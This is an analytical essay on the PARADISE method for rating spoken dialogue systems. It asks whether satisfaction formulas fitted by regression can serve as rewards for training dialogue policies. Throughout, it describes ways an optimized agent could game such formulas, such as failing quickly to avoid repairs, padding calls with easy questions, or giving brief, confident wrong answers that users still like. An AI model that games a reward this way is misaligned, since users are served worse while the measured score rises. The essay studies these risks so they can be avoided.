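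Ash and colleagues found that maximizing a fitted model frequently leads to such points. In their main example, a regression on medical data from diabetes patients, the settings with the highest prediction combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is physically impossible because the total includes LDL. The leverage at those settings was 8.62, compared with a maximum of 0.18 in the data. Agent C is a much milder case, but unlike that combination, it could be built.

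The regression's margin of error is of little use as a warning. A conventional 95 percent interval for the average rating of calls like Agent C's runs from 2.9 to 4.6, and all three ratings from users with the same kappa fall outside it. The interval accounts for chance variation in the estimated weights, but it is calculated on the assumption that the formula has the right form.

The formula is additive, so each repair lowers the score by the same 0.116 points whether the caller gets the right train or the wrong one, and fewer repairs can always offset a low kappa. Walker and colleagues chose this form because task success and the dialogue costs appeared to contribute independently to satisfaction. They acknowledge in a footnote that later data might show otherwise, and that the formula might then need interaction terms. Here, an interaction term would be kappa multiplied by repairs, which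 would let the benefit of avoiding a repair depend on whether the call succeeded.

Adding that term to the regression on the same sixteen dialogues improves Agent C's predicted rating, lowering it from 3.7 to 2.2. But the 95 percent interval runs from below the bottom of the scale to 4.6, so the data are close to useless for judging such an agent. The term also isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.16), so a researcher who followed the PARADISE procedure of keeping only significant predictors would remove it and return to the additive formula. The problem is due to the data rather than the procedure, since none of the sixteen dialogues is a quick failure and they therefore contain very little information about how callers feel about quick failures.

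### Refitting with Agent C included

Now suppose that eight people try Agent C and each gives it a rating of 1. Refitting the additive formula to all 24 dialogues gives

Performance = 0.89 · N(κ) − 0.53 · N(repairs)

Kappa was about half as important as repairs, but after refitting it is clearly more important. In rating points, the formula becomes 0.81 + 3.91 · κ − 0.068 · repairs. Losing three items out of four now lowers the predicted rating as much as 47 repair utterances do, up from 15. The refitted formula explains 76 percent of the variance, down from 92 percent before the change, while the original formula now explains only about 5 percent across the 24 dialogues.

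The table compares each agent's average rating with the predictions of three formulas. The third formula is a refit that includes the interaction term.

| Agent | Average rating | Original formula | Additive refit | Refit with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| C | 1.0 (assumed) | 3.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The additive refit ranks the agents correctly, but in doing so it describes Agent B less accurately. It can also still be exploited. An agent that made no repairs and got three of every four items right would have a kappa of 0.73 and a predicted rating of 3.7, well above the refitted prediction for Agent B, although one wrong item may be enough to put a caller on the wrong train. The refit with the interaction term explains 94 percent of the variance and describes all three agents well. The interaction term is also highly significant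 when the data include Agent C's calls.

The assumed rating affects the size of these changes but not their direction. If Agent C's callers had rated it 2, the weights would be 0.82 and −0.74, and the fit would explain 83 percent of the variance. If they had rated it 3.7, as the original formula predicted, the weights in rating points would not have changed.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove a general result behind this in *Models as Approximations, Part I*. It concerns populations that have the same average response to any given combination of predictor values and differ only in the mix of combinations. The regression weights depend on the mix if and only if the true relation is not linear. Two studies can therefore arrive at different weights without either making a mistake, because their systems produced different kinds of calls. Buja and colleagues add that a wrong model is more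 likely to look right when the data cover a narrow range. That is how the original formula could explain 92 percent of the variance and still be wrong about Agent C by nearly three points.

The weights of an additive formula therefore describe satisfaction across a particular mix of policies. They depend on callers alone only if callers' satisfaction is actually additive. Otherwise, a change of policy can change the weights by changing the mix.

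Comparing weights before and after such a change can mislead, because PARADISE reports them per standard deviation, and standard deviations depend on the mix too. If Agent C's callers had agreed exactly with the original formula, the standardized weights would still have gone from 0.40 and −0.78 to 0.53 and −1.00, purely because the spread of the measures changed. Only the weights in original units, such as points per repair, would have stayed the same, as they should when the formula still holds.

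### How a real timetable agent compares

An invented example can show that a formula with an excellent fit may rank a terrible agent first, but not that real callers would rate such an agent 1, that real recordings have a gap in the same place, or that any learning system would find it.

The real system most like Agent C is a version of TOOT, AT&T's train-schedule system, that let callers speak freely and did not confirm what it had heard. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan compared it with a version that asked for one item at a time and confirmed each answer. Five newcomers used each version for four tasks. The mean recognition score was 58 percent without confirmation and 88 percent with it. When asked whether they would use the system regularly, callers gave average answers of 1.7 out of 5 without confirmation and 3.5 with it. The gap can't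 be attributed to confirmation alone, because the versions also differed in who led the conversation, but it is in the direction the example assumes.

TOOT's satisfaction formula would not have overrated Agent C. Litman and Pan fitted it to 80 dialogues, including 40 in which callers could switch strategies during the call. The weights are 0.45 on the mean recognition score, 0.33 on task success and −0.14 on elapsed time, and the formula explains 55 percent of the variance. About two thirds of the calls succeeded, so failing instead of succeeding lowers the predicted score by about 0.7. To offset that by speed alone, a call would have to be five standard deviations shorter, which is hardly possible because elapsed time can't go below zero. The invented formula was vulnerable because its largest weight was on a penalty that an agent can avoid by not trying, whereas the largest weights in TOOT's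 formula are on understanding the caller and completing the task.

Litman and Pan also used their formula to predict the effect of a strategy they had not tried, replacing explicit confirmation with implicit confirmation while the system kept the initiative. They expected this would probably raise satisfaction, because calls would get shorter while recognition and task success stayed the same. The formula does not show that these two would stay the same. In Danieli and Gerbino's trials, the implicit version was much faster but completed fewer calls successfully.

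## Do the weights carry over to other systems and other users?

Litman and Pan applied a formula to a strategy whose dialogues had not been used to fit that formula. Walker and colleagues had urged caution about this kind of step in 1997. Their method included a stage in which researchers compare results across agents and tasks to find out which predictors matter generally and which matter only in one system. Several groups have since made such comparisons, but they did not train policies on the formulas, so their results are only indirect evidence about optimization. They are still relevant because training changes how a system behaves. If weights differ greatly between systems that behave differently, a developer has less reason to rely on them after training.

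### Email, trains and voice dialing

The most favorable results come from the PARADISE group. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000), in *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Peformance*, tested whether formulas fitted to part of their data held for other systems, experimental conditions and groups of users. They concluded that the models "generalize well across the two systems" in their data. Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000), in *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, reached the same conclusion about three systems: ELVIS, TOOT and ANNIE, a service for voice dialing and messages. The data from these three systems comprised 544 dialogues, with more than 42 hours of speech. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) gives the explained variance for each test.

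| Fitted to | R² in fitting | Tested on | R² in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of all dialogues | 0.47 | The other 10% | 0.50 |
| 90% of ELVIS dialogues | 0.42 | TOOT | 0.55 |
| 90% of ELVIS dialogues | 0.42 | ANNIE | 0.36 |
| Novice users | 0.47 | Experienced ANNIE users | 0.04 |

A formula fitted to calls to ELVIS, an email service, explained more of the variation in user satisfaction among calls to TOOT, a train service, than among the ELVIS calls. For calls to a dialing service, it explained only slightly less than for the ELVIS calls. This is evidence that the weights are not specific to one system. The formula may have carried over to TOOT because the two services shared two predictors of satisfaction. In the 1998 case studies, callers' own reports of completing the task and the mean recognition score were significant for both. The third predictor was elapsed time for ELVIS and the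 number of interruptions by the caller for TOOT.

However, R² also depends on how much the calls differ from one another, so an R² of 0.55 does not mean that the weights suit TOOT better than ELVIS. If ratings are equally noisy for both systems, predicted scores that vary about 30 percent more among TOOT's calls would be enough to raise R² from 0.42 to 0.55. A high R² also does not guarantee that the average prediction is right. Some researchers calculate R² on new data as a squared correlation, which does not fall if a formula rates every TOOT call five points too high.

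The formula fitted to novice users of ANNIE explained almost none of the variation in experienced users' ratings, which *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* counts as a negative result. Part of the drop may be harmless, because if experienced users nearly all had smooth calls, there was little variation to explain. But for this to account for the whole drop, predicted scores would have to vary only about a fifth as much among experienced users as among novices, assuming equally noisy ratings. It seems more likely that experienced users also judged calls by different criteria. That would matter for any system in regular use, because its callers gain experience. A formula fitted to people's first few calls may not describe the same people a month later, even if the system hasn't changed.

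A developer who applies a formula to another system also has to decide how to rescale the measures. If the developer recomputes the means and standard deviations for each new system, every system's average predicted score will be zero, however good or bad the system is, because rescaled measures always average zero. Hajdinjak and Mihelič advise converting predictions back into survey points by multiplying by the standard deviation of satisfaction and adding its mean. To compare a trained policy with the one it replaced, a developer would have to take all of these means and standard deviations from the original recordings.

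### Replacing the person who managed the dialogue

Moving from email to trains changes nearly everything about a system, whereas training a policy leaves the task and the speech recognizer the same. The closest comparison to training a policy comes from two studies of a weather service by Hajdinjak and Mihelič, who changed little apart from the policy between the two. Both were Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays all or part of the system. In the first study, with 76 users, this person interpreted what users said and decided how to respond. In the second, with 68 users, the person only interpreted the speech, and a newly written program managed the dialogue. Users in both studies had to obtain a particular piece of forecast information and then respond to a situation designed to prompt further questions. They could also ask their own questions.

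Hajdinjak and Mihelič had a person interpret the speech because, they argued, recognition errors affect satisfaction so much that they hide the influence of everything else. With a person listening, kappa averaged 0.94 in the first study and 0.98 in the second. Because the weather database was extremely sparse, they also counted how often the service told users it had no data and how often it directed them to related data it did have.

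They fitted one formula to the survey total and another to the sum of four questions that they thought reflected the quality of the dialogue manager. Those questions asked whether the system understood the user, whether it was easy to find the information, whether it was slow to reply and whether it behaved as expected. All predictors in the table are in standard deviations.

| Study and target | Formula | R² | R² with outliers |
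|---|---|---|---|
| Person, overall | −0.69 no-data answers − 0.16 referrals to available data | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Person, dialogue manager | −0.61 no-data answers − 0.16 referrals to available data + 0.21 reported task completion | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Program, overall | −0.30 share of checking questions + 0.18 kappa − 0.23 elapsed time | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Program, dialogue manager | −0.35 share of checking questions + 0.35 kappa + 0.35 share of answers giving data − 0.17 share of abandoned requests | 0.46 | 0.34 |

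The last column gives the fit before Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed roughly the most unusual tenth of the data. Removing outliers is common in regression, and here it raised R² by 8 to 20 percentage points. But the step is doubtful when the formula will serve as a reward, because the trained policy will also have unusual calls and may learn to produce more of them.

The two formulas for the dialogue manager have no predictor in common. None of the three measures in the first formula was significant in the second study, and only one of the four in the second formula, the share of answers that gave data, had been significant in the first study. Hajdinjak and Mihelič could also model five individual survey questions well in both studies. The number of no-data answers was the most significant predictor for all five when a person ran the dialogue, but for none of them when the program did.

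Hajdinjak and Mihelič attribute the difference to the program, which consistently steered users toward data that the service did have, so missing data no longer lowered their satisfaction. They also considered whether people interpret the survey questions in different ways, but thought this explanation unlikely because the change in significance was so large. Chance doesn't explain the main change well either. With about 60 users, a weight typically has a standard error of about 0.1, so chance could easily account for the loss of a weight of −0.16, but not of −0.61.

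The change may still be smaller than it looks. In the first study, the share of answers giving data and the share reporting no data correlated at −0.8, so a negative weight on one has much the same effect as a positive weight on the other, and the selection procedure may keep only one of them. The weights are also per standard deviation, so the weight on no-data answers would have shrunk if the program rarely gave them, even if each one annoyed people as much as before.

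A policy trained with the first formula as its reward could avoid no-data answers by referring people to related data, as the program did, and users might well be happier. It could also avoid them by reading out a forecast for the wrong day. The overall formula has no measure of task success to distinguish the two, and it has a small penalty for referrals, so it would score the wrong forecast slightly higher. Nobody trained a policy on it, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič do not report average satisfaction in the two studies. Their results therefore show that a new policy can change the weights, but not whether maximizing the old ones would have made users more or less satisfied.

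### Individual callers and averages

A low R² is a much smaller problem for choosing a policy than for predicting how a particular caller felt. What makes one policy better than another is its average satisfaction over many calls, and errors about individual callers mostly cancel in an average. Let b be the formula's average error on the calls that a policy produces, and let s be the standard deviation of its errors around that average. The typical error in the predicted average of n calls is then

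√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose survey totals have a standard deviation of 5 points and the formula leaves 80 percent of their variance unexplained, so s is about 4.5. If b is zero, the prediction for a single caller is typically off by 4.5 points, but the predicted average for 200 callers is off by only 0.3. If the formula instead overrates this policy's calls by 2 points on average, the error stays at about 2 points however many calls are averaged. R² gives little information about b for a new policy, so a formula can be a better or worse reward than its R² suggests.

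Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, found evidence that average predictions can be good even when R² is poor. In one of the two experiments they analyzed, 28 people held 84 dialogues with a spoken system that controlled lamps, a video recorder and other household devices. A hidden person transcribed their speech, and the experimenters inserted errors so that the system received 60, 73, 86 or 100 percent of the words correctly. In the other, 40 people made 197 calls to BoRIS, a restaurant guide for the German city of Bochum. BoRIS had ten versions, which differed in the voice, the recognition accuracy and whether the system confirmed information explicitly or implicitly.

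The formulas explained 58 percent of the variance in overall ratings for the household system and 47 percent for BoRIS. When Engelbrecht and Möller left out each user in turn, fitted the formulas to the rest, and predicted the omitted user's ratings, these figures fell to 20 and 24 percent. But the average predictions for each level of recognition accuracy still followed the average ratings closely. Ratings dropped quickly for the household system once accuracy fell below 73 percent, while for BoRIS they dropped when accuracy was below about 80 percent and hardly improved above that level. A designer would have drawn the same conclusions from the predictions as from the ratings. The predictions also reproduced a large drop in ratings for BoRIS's synthetic voice, but not the smaller differences between recorded speakers.

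These results are encouraging, but every version of each system was in the data used for fitting. Leaving out one user removes only a few calls, and other users' calls with the same versions remain. If the formula badly misjudged a version's average, least squares would adjust the weights to reduce the large squared errors on that version's calls, as far as the predictors allow. A version outside the data has no influence on the weights, which is how the invented formula for train-timetable agents could describe Agents A and B well and still be far off about Agent C. A developer who wants to know how a formula will do on a new policy would learn more by leaving out all the calls from one version at a time.

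The synthetic voice is a reason for particular caution. The measures that Engelbrecht and Möller describe concern efficiency, the appropriateness of the system's replies and users' mistakes, none of which measures how a voice sounds. The formula's predictions presumably reflected the voice through other measures that happened to differ between versions. This works as long as those measures remain correlated with the voice. A policy that changed them but kept the synthetic voice would get a better predicted rating without fixing the problem.

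In this experiment, the choice between explicit and implicit confirmation most resembles a decision by a dialogue policy. Users rated the two almost identically (F = 0.02, where F compares the difference between groups with the scatter within them), while the formula predicted a larger difference (F = 2.88). Engelbrecht and Möller note that neither difference is statistically significant, so a researcher would reach the same conclusion either way. But a policy optimizer would choose whichever strategy had the higher predicted average, without testing for significance. If the two groups were about equal in size, the predicted difference was roughly a sixth of a standard deviation of the ratings, and the measured one about a fiftieth. The measured difference has a margin of error of more than a quarter of a standard deviation, so the formula might have been right, but the ratings don't support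 preferring the strategy an optimizer would have chosen.

### People who rate the same call differently

Much of what a formula fails to explain comes from differences between callers. *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems* (Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues, 2009) reported that PARADISE formulas had usually explained about half of the variation in satisfaction, and that formulas for different systems usually contained different predictors and weights. Average ratings were quite predictable when the formula was fitted to data from all the system versions together. To find out why individual ratings were much harder to predict, Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues had 25 people go through the same five scripted calls to a version of BoRIS. A hidden person played the system's prompts, including planned misunderstandings, and after every turn users rated the call so far.

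People gave different ratings to practically the same call. Before anything had gone wrong, some rated it 3 out of 5 and others 5. Most lowered their rating after a misunderstanding, but some raised it. Those who raised it told Engelbrecht and colleagues in interviews that they liked how the system had responded, with help and a rephrased question.

A person who rates every call one point lower than other people do adds noise to the ratings but doesn't change which policy is best. When Engelbrecht and colleagues equalized each user's average and spread, the share of variance explained by task success rose from 15 to 24 percent, so part of the poor fit comes from harmless differences like this. Disagreement about whether a help message is welcome is more serious. If a help message lowers the rating by one point for 70 percent of callers and raises it by one for the rest, its average effect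 is −0.4, and a policy should leave it out. If the proportions are reversed, the effect is +0.4, and a policy should include it. A formula fitted to the first group would lead to the wrong policy for the second, even though no individual's reactions have changed. Engelbrecht and colleagues conclude that different groups of users need different models, and that the best dialogue strategy may also differ between groups.

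Their experiment also revealed a weakness in predictors that only count events. Users were fairly forgiving, and their ratings recovered once a problem was over. A call with two misunderstandings at the start can have the same counts as one with two at the end, so a policy that maximizes a formula based on counts gets no credit for recovering well. Engelbrecht and colleagues could explain 76 percent of the variance using a person's previous two ratings, the current errors, the type of utterance and some facts about the person. But a system could use that model only if it kept asking callers for ratings, which a satisfaction formula is meant to avoid.

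Ratings also depend on how researchers collect them. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* cites findings that people in laboratory studies forget parts of their assigned task and so misjudge whether they completed it. When feedback is optional, as it is for most services in public use, the ratings tend to come from the better interactions. A formula fitted in the laboratory could therefore appear to underestimate satisfaction when checked against voluntary ratings, because the sample has changed.

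### What a survey total can hide

In 2000 Hone and Graham objected to adding up the survey answers. According to Hajdinjak and Mihelič, they also argued that the choice of questions was based on neither theory nor well-conducted research. A 2003 Dutch study, *Evaluation of a Speech-driven Telephone Information Service Using the PARADISE framework*, supports the objection to adding up the answers. In it, Smeele and Waals analyzed survey answers from 63 employees of the research organization TNO who had called Irene, an automated flight-information service.

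The survey answers mostly fell into two groups. One contained the questions about speech understanding, ease of the task, expected behavior and future use, along with an overall grade out of ten. The other contained the questions about how easy the voice was to understand and whether callers knew what they could say. A question about pace did not fit well in either group. The logged measures predicted every item in the group with the grade, but did not predict any of the voice, pace or what-to-say answers. In practice, a formula for the survey total therefore predicts only part of it. If a policy made calls confusing or badly paced without changing the logged measures, the survey total would fall with no change in the predicted total.

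Hajdinjak and Mihelič similarly could not model some single questions, including future use in the first weather study and pace and knowing what to say in the second. They suggested adding up only the questions that concern the part of the system under study, which raised R² from 0.26 to 0.46 in the second study. This shorter total is sensible for evaluating a dialogue manager, but they chose its four questions partly because these were easy to model. A developer who used it as a reward would leave out things that callers care about because the logs don't capture them.

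When Smeele and Waals added the grade to the total, the formula explained 63 percent of the variance, up from 48 percent, and they recommended the extended version. But the two percentages are for different totals. The grade is out of ten and the other answers are out of five, so the grade counts for about twice as much as each of the others, and it is also easy to predict. The extended total can therefore be more predictable without measuring satisfaction any better.

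The choice of total also changed the formula. With the grade included, the weights were 0.39 on task success, 0.32 on the number of turns the caller took, and −0.33 on recognition errors. Without the grade, task success dropped out, and the weights became 0.48 on the caller's turns and −0.51 on recognition errors. Both versions have a positive weight on the number of turns, so callers who took more turns were more satisfied, whereas longer calls lower the score in TOOT's formula.

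The likely reason is that short calls to Irene had often broken down at the start, while longer ones had got further. In the logs, 15 of the 21 unsuccessful calls went wrong at the first step, where callers had to give the departure city. The number of turns is therefore a good predictor for Irene, but a poor guide to how the system should behave. Smeele and Waals write that improving the three factors can effectively increase satisfaction, but a policy that took the weight on turns literally would ask callers more questions than necessary, whereas one trained on TOOT's formula would try to ask fewer. When a weight changes sign between systems, it can't be the effect of the measure in both unless callers to the two services want opposite things, and people booking flights are very unlikely to want extra questions.

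### Objections to the straight line

*Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012) reports Larsen's 2003 argument that neither theory nor experiments supported writing performance as a linear function of task completion and dialogue costs. Walker and colleagues had assumed this form, so Larsen was right that it needed testing.

Later evidence on this objection is mixed. In Engelbrecht and Möller's experiments, ratings dropped steeply at low recognition accuracy and leveled off at high accuracy, yet their linear formulas reproduced this curve. A linear formula can do this because poor recognition also affects other predictors in the formula, such as call length, which can rise steeply when accuracy is low. Researchers had also by then tried methods that don't assume a straight line, such as decision trees, which split dialogues into groups, but Engelbrecht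 and Möller describe the resulting R² values as still unsatisfactorily low. So assuming a straight line is probably not the main reason that the formulas explain only half of the variation.

A straight line and a curve that fit the recorded calls about equally well can still differ greatly on new kinds of calls, which could be a serious problem for optimization. Larsen's objection therefore matters more when the formula serves as a reward than when it only summarizes an experiment, even though comparing R² values would not show the problem.

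El Asri and colleagues also note that a system can't always compute task completion automatically. A system that learns during live calls would have to do without it or ask the caller. If a developer leaves completion out, the remaining weights change to compensate, and the policy can then complete fewer tasks to lower dialogue costs without reducing predicted satisfaction.

### Librarians and language models

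The method has also produced weak or surprising formulas outside telephone services. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (2011), Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied it to conversations between library patrons and human librarians. Task success and dialogue costs alone did not predict satisfaction well. Adding two other counts helped somewhat. One was how often the speakers overlapped while talking about something other than the task, which Passonneau and colleagues think reflects rapport. The other was the number of requests that named no specific book, which indicates how often the librarian turned a vague wish into a particular title.

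A system optimized for either measure could score higher without serving users better. If rapport causes people to talk over each other, a machine that interrupts callers will increase the overlap without creating rapport. Vague requests gave a good librarian the chance to help. A system that encouraged such requests but couldn't find suitable books would score higher without helping patrons.

A recent study applied PARADISE to a modern language-model assistant. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot to check whether a health-records program met privacy and security requirements taken from US regulations. They started with 21 candidate predictors and 32 dialogues, and arrived at

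Satisfaction = −0.58 · N(words per response) − 0.49 · N(turns giving data) + 0.42 · N(proactive turns)

Satisfaction was lower with long answers and many data-giving turns, and higher when the assistant took initiative. The number of data-giving turns correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so that term is practically a penalty on dialogue length. Task success was the last predictor the procedure eliminated (p = 0.13), at a step where R² was 0.42.

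Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues infer that the assistant's accuracy did not predict satisfaction. The regression is weak evidence for this because it has 21 predictors and only 32 dialogues. With that few dialogues, 21 columns of random numbers would be expected to give an R² of about 0.68, and their full set of predictors gave 0.73. Their direct comparison is more convincing. On a four-point scale of agreement, programmers gave the assistant's judgments on whether requirements were met an average of 3.27, but those judgments had an F1 score of only 0.38 against experts' answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. The code locations that the assistant cited as evidence had an average rating of 3.34 and an F1 score of 0.20. In one case the assistant cited code for resetting passwords as proof that the program had a procedure for creating them, and the programmer strongly agreed.

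The researchers warn developers not to optimize an agent against their formula, because that would probably make the agent's wrong answers more convincing. This is good advice, but it concerns a different failure from the one that Hajdinjak and Mihelič's results raise. If programmers are pleased with brief, confident and wrong answers, a formula that leads to such answers may still predict satisfaction well. Satisfaction itself would then be a poor guide to the assistant's quality. Measuring satisfaction again after training would reveal a formula that had stopped predicting it, but would not reveal this problem.

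### When different weights would change the policy

A change in the weights harms optimization only if it changes which policy scores highest. With TOOT's weights of 0.45 on the recognition score and −0.14 on elapsed time, a strategy that raises recognition by one standard deviation raises predicted satisfaction as long as it lengthens calls by less than 0.45 / 0.14 = 3.2 standard deviations. If a refit halved the weight on recognition and doubled the weight on time, that limit would fall to 0.8. Strategies that add between 0.8 and 3.2 standard deviations of time for each one of recognition would then lower predicted satisfaction. Those that add less would still raise it, so a developer whose options all add little time would make the same choice with either set of weights.

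A change of sign is worse, because it reverses the direction in which a policy moves. Losing a predictor that had kept the policy from doing harm is also worse, as when task success drops out of Irene's formula. Poor transfer of this sort is good evidence that at least some weights are not effects that hold everywhere. It doesn't show that a formula will fail on the system it came from, where the task, the recognizer and most of the callers stay the same after training. A test on a different system can be too severe for judging how the formula will do on its original one.

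The transfer tests are too lenient in another respect. Designers built ELVIS, TOOT and ANNIE to be useful, and didn't choose any of them for its score under a formula fitted to another. The calls in the tests were therefore not especially likely to be ones that the formula overrates. Training a system to score well on the formula makes such calls more common, if the system can produce them. A formula that predicts satisfaction well on these three systems can therefore still be badly wrong about a system selected using that formula.

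## An email agent trained on its satisfaction formula

In her 2000 experiment, Walker selected a version of ELVIS by its score under a satisfaction formula and then surveyed people who called it. They were more satisfied than earlier callers. This is evidence against reward hacking, but the formula accounts for very little of the improvement, and only six people took part in the test.

### The training calls

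Seventy-three people called ELVIS three times each, which produced 219 training dialogues. In each call they had to find information in a small inbox, for example the time and place of a meeting from Kim's message and then Lee's phone number. Afterwards they answered the satisfaction survey on a web page and reported there whether they had completed the task.

ELVIS randomly varied its initiative style, how it summarized folders and how it presented messages. In the system-initiative style, a caller reached Kim's messages by answering successive prompts with "Read", "Sender" and "Kim". In the mixed-initiative style, ELVIS announced that it had the mail and waited for a request like "Read me my messages from Kim". It summarized a folder by both sender and subject, by whichever was more informative at the time, or by whichever the caller chose when asked. When several messages matched a request,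 it listed them and started reading the first, only listed them, or listed them and explained how to pick one. Once ELVIS chose a strategy, it kept to it for the rest of the call to avoid confusing people.

Walker's regression produced this formula:

Performance = 0.27 · N(reported completion) + 0.54 · N(mean recognition score) − 0.09 · N(barge-in rate) + 0.15 · N(rejection rate)

A barge-in occurs when the caller interrupts the system, and a rejection occurs when the system replies that it did not understand. The regression's degrees of freedom imply that it used 197 of the 219 dialogues.

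### The formula as a target

The AT&T researchers had already fitted several satisfaction formulas for ELVIS. The first came from a 12-person pilot described in *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (Walker, Hindle and colleagues, 1997). *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* (Walker, Fromer and Narayanan, 1998) used a second, fitted to calls by another 36 people. Fromer's master's thesis, *Learning Optimal Discourse Strategies in a Spoken Dialogue System* (1998), added calls by 31 students.

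| Dialogues | Weights | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (1997 pilot) | 0.63 recognition, −0.32 user turns | 0.42 |
| 108 (1998) | 0.47 recognition, 0.21 completion, −0.15 elapsed time | 0.38 |
| 232 (Fromer) | 0.54 recognition, −0.34 elapsed time, 0.26 system turns, 0.25 completion, 0.20 rejections, −0.10 barge-ins | 0.37 |
| 219 (2000) | 0.54 recognition, 0.27 completion, 0.15 rejection rate, −0.09 barge-in rate | 0.39 |

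Recognition has the largest weight every time, which is reassuring, although some of these data sets overlap. The smaller weights are much less stable. Fromer's formula gives system turns a positive weight, which she called "nonintuitive". When she fitted another formula without elapsed time or barge-ins, that weight changed from 0.26 to −0.09. Other things equal, a system that talked more often would raise its score under the first formula and lower it under the second.

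Fromer found the positive weight on rejections unintuitive too, and suggested that rejections might work like help messages or trade off against other predictors. A trade-off is likely, since the recognition score already takes rejections into account.

Suppose, for example, that a rejected utterance counts as zero recognition, and that the standard deviation is 0.15 for recognition scores and 0.07 for rejection rates. In a call with 20 utterances, one more rejection adds 0.05 to the rejection rate, which raises the predicted score by 0.11. If ELVIS would otherwise have understood the utterance, the recognition score also drops by 0.05, which lowers the predicted score by 0.18, more than the rejection added. If ELVIS would have misunderstood the utterance completely, the recognition score stays the same and the predicted score rises.

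On these numbers, the formula predicts higher satisfaction if the system rejects anything it has less than about a 60 percent chance of understanding. This rule is fairly sensible, because acting on a wrong guess may annoy people more than asking them to repeat themselves. But the weight reflects only a correlation, and ELVIS could not exploit it. In the training calls, the weight counted slightly against system-initiative, which had the lower rejection rate (0.04, against 0.08 for mixed-initiative).

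The recognition score was easier to influence. System-initiative prompts limit what callers say to a few short phrases, so the recognizer only has to tell those phrases apart. In the training calls, this style averaged a recognition score of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for mixed-initiative.

Part of that gap comes from how the score is averaged. If a caller says "Read", "Sender" and "Kim" and ELVIS gets only the name wrong, two of three utterances are right and the average is 0.67. If the caller instead says "Read me my messages from Kim" and ELVIS makes the same mistake, it has understood one of two concepts and scores 0.5, though the caller is no worse off. The final formula also has no penalty for length, so a system could raise its predicted score by asking extra questions whose answers are easy to recognize. Adding ten understood answers to a call with 16 of 20 utterances understood would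 raise the recognition score from 0.80 to 0.87.

But system-initiative also improved recognition when callers asked for messages by sender. *What Can I Say?* (Walker, Fromer and colleagues, 1998) reports that the mixed-initiative version misunderstood 43 percent of the sender names in these requests. With system-initiative, selecting messages by sender succeeded 76 percent of the time. So the higher score was mostly a real improvement, although a system with more freedom could have raised it in less useful ways.

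### What random assignment established

The best evidence that callers preferred system-initiative is the 1998 comparison by Walker and colleagues, who randomly assigned 36 people to one of the two styles for three calls each. Average satisfaction was 26.6 with system-initiative and 23.7 with mixed-initiative (p = 0.02, although the printed F statistic implies a much smaller p-value). Callers preferred system-initiative even though its calls were longer, averaging 26 user turns instead of 18 and 329 seconds instead of 289.

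Callers were randomly assigned to a style, so the differences in satisfaction and recognition estimate the style's effects. They don't show how much recognition itself affects satisfaction, because system-initiative also told people what they could say and led ELVIS to play about half as many of the prompts it used when a caller fell silent. People may have liked the guidance, which the formula omits, and cared less about recognition than the formula implies.

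The same experiment roughly shows what happens when recognition improves for other reasons. Over three calls, people using the mixed-initiative version learned how to talk to it. Their average recognition score rose from 0.68 to 0.76, and their calls shortened from 333 seconds to 233. Both changes raise the satisfaction predicted by the formula fitted to these dialogues, but reported satisfaction went from about 23.8 to 24.4, which is not a significant increase. Eighteen people are too few to rule out a real gain of a point or two, but the result is a reason to doubt that the formula's weights measure causal effects on satisfaction.

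In the pilot, the mixed-initiative version's predicted performance rose from −0.27 on the first call to 0.125 on the third, and in their 1997 paper Walker and colleagues considered it likely to overtake system-initiative as people gained experience. But in the larger experiment, average satisfaction with the third mixed-initiative call was still below the 27.2 average for the first system-initiative call.

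The corresponding 3.9-point gap in the 2000 training data (28.9 against 25.0) is harder to interpret. Fromer's 31 students all used system-initiative and did a practice task first. Walker's training data probably include the calls from both 1998 experiments, since the averages for mixed-initiative are nearly identical (a recognition score of 0.72 in each, and 17.0 user turns against 17.6). If so, part of the gap reflects different people and more practice. The randomized difference of 2.9 points is the safer estimate.

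### What the system learned

Walker trained the agent with a form of Q-learning. The resulting policy used system-initiative throughout and started reading the first matching message immediately. It summarized messages by both sender and subject early in the call, and later by whichever was more informative.

The choice of system-initiative didn't depend on the details of the formula. With the 1998 formula, Walker and colleagues obtained values of 0.249 for system-initiative and −0.174 for mixed-initiative, and fewer than 50 dialogues were enough to separate them. Fromer obtained 0.247 and −0.252 with her longer formula.

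However, the formulas led to different strategies for reading messages. With the 1998 formula, the best strategy was to start reading the first message. With Fromer's formula, just listing the messages scored highest at every stage of the task, by 0.239 to 0.184 at the start and by smaller margins later. Yet callers gave the versions that only listed messages the lowest average rating, 27.3, compared with 28.9 for those that read the first message and 28.4 for those that explained how to choose one. These differences are small enough to be chance, and some of Fromer's values had not settled by the end of training. She put more trust in a variant that also gave rewards during the call, and other strategies scored highest under that variant. When options differ this little, the formula's smaller weights can determine which one scores highest.

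Training with Walker's formula led to system-initiative and to reading the first message, the same choices that callers' average ratings favored. But most of these callers' calls had been used to fit the formula, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be for strategies that were not in the regression's data.

### Six new callers

Walker then built a version of ELVIS that followed the learned policy, except that it used the later summarizing strategy throughout the call, because outside an experiment the system would have no information about how far a caller had got with a task. Six people new to ELVIS made three calls each, with the same tasks as before.

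| Average per call | Training, system-initiative | Training, mixed-initiative | Training, all | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Reported completion | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
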